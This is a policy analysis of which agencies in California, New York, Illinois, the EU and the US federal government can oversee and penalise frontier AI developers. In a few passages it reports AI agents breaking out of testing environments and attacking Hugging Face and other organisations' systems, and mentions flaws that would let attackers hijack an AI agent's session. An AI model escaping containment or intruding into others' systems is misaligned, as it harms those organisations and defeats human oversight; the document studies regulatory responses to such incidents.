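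The first of these was a real weakness, and neither the division nor the agency that replaced it could have corrected it, because the cost threshold was fixed. But it cannot fully explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses computing power to decide which models it covers. The bigger difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their own safety commitments and keep them.

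### How SB 53 divided the work

SB 53 splits oversight among existing offices. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology will advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

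When the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reviewed SB 53 in August 2025, the bill still required large developers to undergo audits and let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers counted as large. Wiener removed both provisions before the final vote, and a California State Assembly analysis attributes the late changes to "opposition concerns". The attorney general therefore enforces a law whose scope only the Legislature can change. Cities and counties cannot fill the gaps, because the California Legislature's text of SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

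The Office of Emergency Services has plenty of money and staff, but mostly for other purposes. The governor's 2026–27 budget gave it $3 billion and 1,914 positions (California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review, 2026). About $2.4 billion of that was for grants and special programmes. None of its nine divisions specialises in AI. It runs the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff could probably understand an attack by AI agents, but judging whether a developer properly tested a model's weapons capabilities is further from their usual work.

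The table compares who would have done each job under SB 1047 with who does it now.

| Job | SB 1047 in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| See a developer's full safety plan | Division, automatically | Attorney general, on request | Attorney general, if an investigation obtains it |
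| Receive a yearly statement of compliance | Division | Attorney general | Nobody |
| Write guidance on preventing catastrophic harm | Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Nobody has this duty |
| Set standards for auditors | Division, as advice | Government Operations Agency, as binding rules | Nobody, since the law requires no audits |
| Change the computing threshold | Division | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
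| Advise the attorney general on possible violations | Division | Nobody has this duty | Nobody has this duty |
| Sue over a broken safety duty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### Proposals to fill the gaps

The lack of a technical adviser probably matters most for enforcement before anyone is harmed. If a developer runs its weapons test badly, no California agency is responsible for noticing and telling the attorney general, Rob Bonta. His new AI specialists could do some of that work, but developers do not routinely send them full safety plans. New York's law at least creates an office for frontier AI.

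Bills from California's 2025–26 session proposed restoring parts of the division without reviving the division itself. SB 69 would give the attorney general technical staff. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That resembles the accreditation scheme in early versions of SB 1047, but it would apply only to audits that another state law requires. OpenAI has asked for SB 53 to be extended to models in training or evaluation. This would produce more reports, but they would help only if someone qualified read them.

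A proposed ballot measure would go well beyond the original division by creating a commission to regulate frontier AI companies. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature on the budget, the commission could investigate companies, certify independent evaluators and issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophe. In limited circumstances, it could delay a company's plan to make its AI more capable. For certain violations, it could fine a company up to 20 per cent of its California revenue. For a company with $1 billion in California revenue, that would be $200 million, or 200 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

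The commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, paid mostly from fees, assessments and penalties, according to an estimate the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) sent to Bonta in January. The office writes such estimates before a measure's supporters can start collecting signatures, so this one doesn't show that voters want a commission. The larger budget would help with salaries, but the commission would still have to compete with frontier developers for the people best able to judge their models.

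## What specialist overseers exist now?

Three kinds of specialist overseer for frontier developers exist or will soon: a new office in New York's financial regulator, private auditors in Illinois, and the European Union's AI Office. Only the AI Office can already demand documents, test models and fine developers, and it can do so before anyone is hurt. New York's office starts in January 2027 and will have more power to ask questions than to punish. The Illinois audits begin a year later.

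### New York's office

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office will receive developers' risk summaries and must review their incident reports. Members of the public can report incidents too. From 2028 the office will write a yearly report for the governor and legislative leaders, with anonymised information about incidents and any changes to the law that it recommends.

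The office's main advantage over California's agencies is that it can make rules. It may adopt any regulations it needs to carry out the Act, and may consider new reporting requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks or explain what happened after an incident. It could therefore require each developer to list every test it had promised and the date it ran each one, which would expose a skipped weapons test without a whistleblower. It probably could not order a particular test or block a release, because the Act gives it no say over whether a model is safe enough.

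Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The statement lists the company's name, addresses and main owners, and three people officials can contact. Unlike a licensing body, the office has no power under the Act to refuse a statement because a model seems dangerous.

The Act sets no headcount or budget for the office. Large developers will pay "pro rata shares" of all its direct and indirect costs. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law, which has the same thresholds as the Act, covers perhaps a dozen companies. If 12 developers split an annual budget of $10 million equally, each would pay about $830,000, so a lack of money should not limit the office.

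### Who can punish which breach in New York

Lawyers' summaries of the Act disagree about who enforces it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* says the department has broad enforcement authority and lists the million-dollar penalties without saying who may seek them. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which the statute supports, says the attorney general may seek those penalties and the office is limited to a much smaller fine.

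| What a large frontier developer did | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a test that its framework promised | Attorney general, by suing | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Failed to publish or send a required document | Attorney general, by suing | The same |
| Made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance | Attorney general, by suing | The same |
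| Failed to report a critical safety incident | Attorney general, by suing | The same |
| Filed no disclosure statement, or left false information in one | The office, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| Did not pay its share of the office's costs | The office, after notice and a hearing | The amount it owes |

A developer that never filed a disclosure statement would owe the office $365,000 after a year. Wiley reads the attorney general's powers as also covering a missing statement. That seems right, because the Act says the office's fines are in addition to any others.

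The million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company that trains a frontier model but has annual revenue of $500 million or less must still publish a basic report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for failing to do so. A well-funded new company could train a very capable model long before it had that much revenue.

The Act also gives the power to sue to the attorney general rather than to the office whose specialists will understand the reports. If a specialist noticed that a developer's risk summary omitted a promised weapons test, the office could not fine the developer for skipping it. The office must consider sending such summaries to the attorney general, but may decide not to. The attorney general can sue without the office's permission, but first has to learn that something is wrong.

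### What a financial regulator brings

The department has nearly a decade of experience in a related field, cybersecurity. Its rule, which took effect in March 2017, makes banks, insurers and other financial companies certify their compliance every year and report incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in the RAISE Act. In July 2020 the department brought its first charges under the rule, accusing First American Title Insurance of leaving hundreds of millions of customer documents exposed on its website. The company settled for $1 million in November 2023. In January 2025 PayPal paid $2 million after the department found that it had not used qualified staff for important cybersecurity work.

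Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the department may seek a similar leading role in AI. The PayPal case is a good sign because the department examined how the company staffed and trained its security teams, which is similar to examining whether a developer tested a model competently. The First American case is less encouraging because it ended more than six years after the rule took effect, enough time for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced. In both cases, the department acted only after the company had exposed customers' data.

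The department also has much more power over a bank than it will have over an AI developer. It can send examiners into a bank, negotiate a penalty without going to court, and threaten the bank's licence. AI developers need no licence from the department, and the RAISE Act gives the new office no express right to inspect their records or test their models.

Its experience with AI mostly involves companies that use the technology, such as insurers that set prices with it. The office will have to recruit people who can judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is a different skill.

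The governor appoints the head of the department, so the department may be cautious if the governor is. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed with legislators to amend it. New York's voters elect the attorney general separately, which gives the law a second enforcer who is independent of the department.

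### Private auditors in Illinois

Illinois relies on outside auditors for checks that a state agency might lack the staff to do. Its SB 315 is now law as Public Act 104-0538. Levi and colleagues date the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Akerman.

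Auditors will check each year whether each large developer has followed its framework and met its publication duties. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the authority to do their jobs. The lead auditor must sign the report.

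An audit is probably the best chance under any of the three state laws of catching a skipped test without a whistleblower, because an auditor with the full framework and the company's records can check whether each promised test was done. But the auditor might find out late. If a developer skips its weapons test in February 2028 and the auditor starts work the following January, the untested model could be on sale for a year before anyone outside the company knows.

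A badly run test is harder to catch, because the audit covers legal compliance and not the model's safety. If a framework promises only "appropriate" testing for weapons capabilities, an auditor could think the testing was poor and still conclude that the developer had substantially complied.

It is also unclear who will do the audits. Latham & Watkins warns that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected that Illinois had not yet established "the necessary infrastructure, standards, or qualified evaluators". It wanted the state to copy Virginia and Connecticut, which told state agencies to study the idea before requiring anything. Akerman also says there is no widely recognised certification or licensing for AI safety auditors.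 Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that large international accounting firms were among those entering the field.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the first audits roughly a year and a half after the Illinois bill's passage. The trade group may well be right that this is too short for good audits in 2028. But it is a weaker argument for waiting, since few firms would build an expensive auditing practice before anyone had to hire them. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, which could give the market an earlier start. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to pay for the Illinois audits, both supported the bill.

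### Who may act on a bad audit

The auditor reports to the developer, not the state. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Even if either office asks to see more, the Illinois Act lets the developer redact trade secrets and security details. But the Act also exempts any unredacted report "in the possession of" those two offices from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes, presumably through an investigation.

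Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. The emergency agency can read the report but cannot fine anyone. A bad audit is evidence of a violation, though not a violation in itself, if it shows, for example, that the developer broke its framework or misled the public about following it. The attorney general would then have to prove the breach, perhaps without the auditor's notes, because the developer may restrict access to them.

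Failing to hire an auditor is a separate violation, according to Akerman. A developer that expected a terrible report might still prefer to pay a $1 million penalty than be audited, although refusing an audit would also attract attention.

Akerman also leaves open whether private plaintiffs could use a violation to support a claim under a general consumer protection law. If they can, the audits may matter more to them than to the state. A customer who had paid for a tested model would find the evidence on the developer's website. The developer, which would be paying the auditor, would then have a strong reason to want a vaguely worded report.

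### When the developer pays the auditor

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this conflict of interest matters a great deal. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. A 2013 study by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan compared this system with one in which auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they visited cut their pollution.

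Illinois has adopted almost none of these safeguards. The developer chooses and pays its own auditor, and nobody has to repeat the auditor's work. An auditor has perhaps a dozen possible clients, so losing one over a harsh report would badly hurt its business.

The ban on financial interests clearly stops an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it may not stop the auditor from selling the developer other services. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress limited the other services that auditors could sell to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect those auditors. Illinois will already collect fees from developers to run its law, so it could also collect the auditors' fees and assign the auditors itself.

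### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

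The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it poses. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. So a European official can ask whether a developer has done enough about a danger, not only whether it kept its own promises.

The office would usually begin by requesting documents and information. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and bring in independent experts. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

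The office can use any of these powers before anyone is injured. If a developer had skipped its weapons test, the office could ask for the results, learn that none existed, arrange a test, and keep the model off the European market until the developer dealt with any problems the test revealed. An American state attorney general would need several laws and a judge's agreement to do the same.

The AI Office may have too few staff to oversee the most advanced models. In 2025 the Commission put the total at more than 125, but only some of them do this work, because the office also handles research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. It does have more technical help than any American state has arranged. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert it to a systemic risk. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*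 that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The EU AI Office is only partly independent. Most leading developers are American, so European officials have less reason to protect them as local employers. But the office is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency, and the Commission also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. A decision to recall an American company's best model would be hard to keep out of those negotiations.

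### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, and that the office had been "very cooperative" until then.

The Commission's tone sharpened after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, one of whose models had also got into the systems of three outside organisations (dpa-AFX,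 *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the EU AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as Constantin explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

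California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants much the same information from OpenAI, but his subpoenas produced little, so he sued. The AI Office can threaten a fine for an incomplete answer, although it has not announced one. It also questioned several developers at once, while Bonta's lawsuit covers only OpenAI.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Constantin reports that lawyers quoted in the debate say it does not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On that reading, the office could regulate a chatbot on sale in Paris but not the experiment in which a more capable model broke into another company's computers.

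The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this may not help the Commission much, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside one.

The Commission can argue better from the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the Act expressly includes risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. That wording would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. The argument is strongest if the agents ran on a model the developer already sold in Europe, and weakest if they ran on an experimental model it never released.

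Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even an unreleased model may be covered by the Act. The Act's introductory text partly supports this. It excludes models used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write code for its public chatbot might not qualify for this exclusion.

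*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under the Act, but that developers might not have to report future incidents. A likely difficulty is that the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent's escape might not qualify if it caused no harm, even though it would be an excellent warning. California's reporting duty has the same weakness. In the EU, the AI Office can at least work around it by requesting information, which does not require a serious incident.

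### Can European consumer groups sue?

European law also lets some private organisations act before anyone has lost anything. Under the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, each country approves bodies, typically consumer associations, that can sue companies for breaking certain EU laws. The breach must harm, or be able to harm, consumers' collective interests. To get an order stopping the breach, a body does not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the company was careless. It has to show harm to consumers only if it seeks compensation.

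An approved body can sue without showing the injury that Article III requires or the financial loss that California's UCL requires. To be approved for cross-border suits, for example, a body must be a nonprofit with a record of protecting consumers and be independent of anyone with a commercial interest in the case. These conditions exclude law firms looking for fees and companies hoping to harass a competitor.

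The AI Act is on the directive's list of laws, so a consumer group can use the directive against a company whose AI product breaks the Act's rules. Whether the group can enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models is less certain. The Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the chapter containing those duties, and a developer would argue that a national court therefore cannot enforce it at a consumer group's request. The group could answer that "exclusive" only divides work between public authorities, and that legislators put the whole Act on the list without leaving that chapter out. Both readings are plausible, and the dispute would probably end up at the EU's Court of Justice.

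The group would also have to connect the breach to consumers. That should be possible if a developer sold a chatbot to the public without the required safety testing, since its users might be at risk. It would be much harder if the breach involved an experiment inside a laboratory or an attack on a business such as Hugging Face. If a danger threatens everyone rather than consumers in particular, the AI Office is likely to remain the only realistic enforcer in Europe.

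### An agency that hardly used its power

New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows that a legal power can achieve little if the agency holding it does not look for breaches. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must tell job applicants, have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and publish the results. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation without showing that the software treated anyone unfairly.

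In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one not complying. DiNapoli's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews.

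The 17 cases were potential violations, so some of the employers may have had a good explanation. But the department and the auditors examined the same companies, which suggests that the department missed problems because of how it examined them, not because it had too few leads.

According to the comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department struggled most when an employer had neither disclosed its use of AI nor posted an audit. Applicants often did not know that software was screening them, so they had no reason to complain. A skipped weapons test would be at least as hard to see, and an office that waits for complaints or incident reports would probably miss it, whatever penalties the law allowed.

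The city department has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York State's new AI office will have an easier job in one respect, because it will have only about a dozen large frontier developers to watch, while the city has far more employers than its department could ever inspect. The state office could review every framework each year and ask for proof of each promised test, but it would first have to write a rule requiring developers to answer.

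## Can federal agencies do the job, and can Washington stop the states?

Federal agencies could do part of the job. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a dangerous business practice before it hurts anyone, and the Commerce Department has staff who can test frontier models. But neither has both the power to punish and the skill to test, and since June 2026 the president has been able to fire the FTC's leaders for any reason. The president cannot stop the states from enforcing their own AI safety laws without Congress. Congress could stop them, but had not done so by early December 2026.

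### The FTC and "likely" harm

The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its broadest power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act (*15 U.S.C. § 45* (2018)), which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone has been injured.

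Suppose the FTC sued the developer that skipped its promised weapons test. Ordinary people cannot avoid a weapon that a stranger builds, and launching two weeks earlier is a small benefit. The developer might blame the stranger, but that defence failed in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), where the Ninth Circuit held a company responsible for a website that fraudsters used to write cheques on other people's bank accounts. The FTC would struggle most to prove that an injury was likely.

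The FTC had the same difficulty with LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. LimeWire, a file-sharing program on a billing manager's computer, exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people to a network of at least two million users. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file. An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case because nobody had been hurt or was likely to be. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016, reasoning that a small chance of harm can be enough if the harm would be large.

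That is close to the sliding scale in *Baur*, the mad cow case, and it would suit a catastrophic AI risk well. But the Eleventh Circuit doubted it when suspending the FTC's order later in 2016, saying it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. On that reading, a case based on a breach that added 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a disaster, as in the earlier example, would probably fail.

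The court never settled the point, because it threw out the order for a different reason. The FTC had told LabMD to set up a reasonable data security programme. According to Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD* (2018), the court held that a company cannot be made to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". A company that breaks an FTC order risks heavy penalties, so it has to be able to tell what the order requires. An order to "test models adequately" would have the same defect. An order to run four named tests before every release should be specific enough, but the FTC would need someone who knows which tests to require.

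Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, wrote that an unfair practice must also violate a policy already established in a statute, court decisions or the Constitution. If a developer skipped a test, the FTC could point to the law of negligence, or perhaps to SB 53, as the source of that policy. The Eleventh Circuit, which decided *LabMD*, covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. A national AI developer could therefore choose to bring its challenge there.

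The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice. It has to hold a hearing and order the company to stop, and can then seek penalties if the company disobeys. The maximum penalty is now more than $50,000 per violation, up from the statute's original $10,000 because of inflation adjustments. Each day of disobedience counts as a separate violation, so a year could cost a company over $18 million. But the FTC's case against LabMD took almost five years from complaint to appeal decision, and the FTC lost. The FTC can move faster by asking a federal judge for an injunction when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

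Deception is easier to prove because the FTC would not have to estimate the chance of an attack. It would have to show that a developer's claims about its testing were likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. But the case would depend on what the developer had told the public, as with California's suit against OpenAI.

Congress can also punish the FTC for going too far. In 1978 the FTC tried to use its unfairness power to ban all advertising aimed at children. Tjoflat recounts that Congress responded by refusing to fund the agency, which had to close for several days.

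### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks from their products. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. If so, the FTC, unlike California's attorney general, began investigating before it had an obvious victim.

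Two weeks later the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Curi's unnamed source also said the FTC plans to make senior executives testify. The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC is at least considering a deception case.

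Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, one of the research groups that examined the July attack with OpenAI's permission. The FTC may have included METR only because it has useful documents. But outside evaluators have small budgets, and some might take on less of this work if it could lead to a long federal subpoena.

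FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, but he has also accused leading developers of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. One earlier case suggests that he would be reluctant to punish a developer for what a stranger might do with its model. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of an unfair practice because customers could use it to produce endless fake reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson in charge, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, partly because the administration wanted to remove burdens on AI.

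### Testers who cannot punish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has much of the expertise that the FTC lacks. It tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

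OpenAI did so voluntarily. CAISI cannot demand access to a model, order a repair or impose a fine. If a developer stopped cooperating, CAISI's staff could do little except complain, and they have some reason to avoid upsetting a company whose next model they hope to test. CAISI's work also does not automatically help the agencies that can sue, because a developer may share information with testers only on condition that they keep it confidential.

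In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The executive summary containing this claim does not name a model that officials blocked or a law they used, so the claim is hard to check. In the clearest recent example of a cancelled release, OpenAI, not the government, halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model did badly in safety tests, as Walker reported.

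No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of sensitive technology, which might cover sending a model's weights abroad, but this does not give it a general power to keep a chatbot from Americans. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial supplies, to make developers report safety test results, but did not require them to wait for approval. Trump cancelled that policy in January 2025.

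If ARI is right, the simplest explanation is that companies agree to wait. A developer that submits a model for voluntary review may find it awkward to launch before officials have finished, especially if it wants government contracts. This pressure can work faster than a lawsuit, and it requires neither an injury nor a statute. But a company cannot appeal an unwritten decision, and the public cannot tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer.

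ARI instead proposes giving senior officials formal power to order a developer to stop training, using or selling a dangerous model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. Government examiners would also check whether developers followed their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks met minimum federal standards. Officials could therefore act if they found that a developer had skipped a promised test or had never promised a good enough one.

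### Who could enforce the White House accord?

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. He compared it to a constitution, but Walker found that the rules resembled what the companies were already doing. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies are supposed to hire auditors before anyone has settled part of what they should check.

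Nobody can sue a company just for breaking a voluntary pledge. The FTC or a state attorney general might bring a deception case if a company told customers it had hired an independent auditor when it had not. Such a case would be harder to bring if the company had only missed a deadline in its pledge and admitted it.

SB 53 offers a better route, because California's attorney general could seek a penalty if a developer promised an outside audit in its published safety framework and then broke that promise. A cautious lawyer would presumably advise the developer to leave the promise out. The administration could also write the commitments into federal contracts, which would give it a remedy against any company that wanted the government's business.

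In October the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Ferguson co-chairs, announced what Curi calls an "industry-wide mandate" to report and fix incidents immediately. Curi mentions no statute authorizing it. Ferguson's two roles could help, since he can remind companies at the task force that the FTC can issue subpoenas. But they also mean that the official who decides whether to sue a developer also helps run the president's negotiations with it.

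### Independence after *Slaughter*

Until 2026, federal law was supposed to protect an FTC chair from that kind of conflict. The president could remove one of the five commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing either of any of these. He told them that keeping them on would be "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities". Slaughter sued to get her job back.

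In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld limits on the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it on his behalf. He also disputed that the old system had produced neutral experts, arguing that officials who need not fear the president often just become more obedient to Congress.

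The ruling concerns only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect commissioners from removal without cause if their commission makes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against private parties or sues them. On the same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, but a new AI commission would have no such history.

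So if Congress created a federal commission modeled on California's Frontier Model Division and let it sue, the president could fire its leaders for suing the wrong company. Congress could still require a quorum, or the votes of commissioners from both parties, before the commission acted. Those rules would make it harder for a president to use the commission against a developer he disliked, but they wouldn't stop it from refusing to act when he wanted to protect a company. Such a refusal is the greater danger when a safety duty has only one enforcer.

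Congress may have more room to make a testing body independent. Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and cited a passage of *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) about bodies that only investigate and inform. Congress might be able to protect the head of a body from removal if it tested models and published the results but could not punish anyone. A state attorney general could then sue using those results, even if the White House opposed the suit.

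### When a penalty needs a jury

Congress must also decide who would hear a case against a developer. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not accuse someone of fraud, try the case before its own judge and impose a fine. This procedure violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury in many civil cases, because the fine was meant to punish and securities fraud closely resembled the fraud claims that juries had traditionally heard.

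A federal AI agency would face the same objection if it fined a developer for lying about its safety tests, but it would have a better argument if the developer had only skipped a test. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let the government impose workplace safety penalties without a jury because Congress had created duties that did not exist at common law. A duty to test AI models for weapons capabilities looks similar. But in *Jarkesy* the Court warned against reading such exceptions broadly, so Congress would take a risk by relying on this one.

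On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court voted 8–1 to uphold a safer model for agency penalties. The Federal Communications Commission had ordered four mobile phone companies to pay about $196 million in total for mishandling customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court allowed this because the orders were not binding. A company could refuse to pay, and the Justice Department would then have to prove the case from scratch to a jury.

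An AI agency could use the same procedure. Its specialists would investigate the skipped test, hear the developer's side and announce a penalty, which might be embarrassing enough to make the developer pay. If the developer didn't pay, the Justice Department would decide whether to sue. The president could stop the case at either the agency or the department. Congress could remove the department's role by letting the agency's own lawyers go to court, but the president could still fire the agency's head.

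*Jarkesy* matters less to the FTC, which already has to go to court to collect penalties. The ruling does not restrict state courts, because the Seventh Amendment's jury right applies only in federal ones. California's highest court decided in 2020 that a judge can hear a UCL penalty case without a jury.

### Can the president block state laws?

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws he considered burdensome. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the worst of them, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. He also asked for a bill that would replace them with a national standard.

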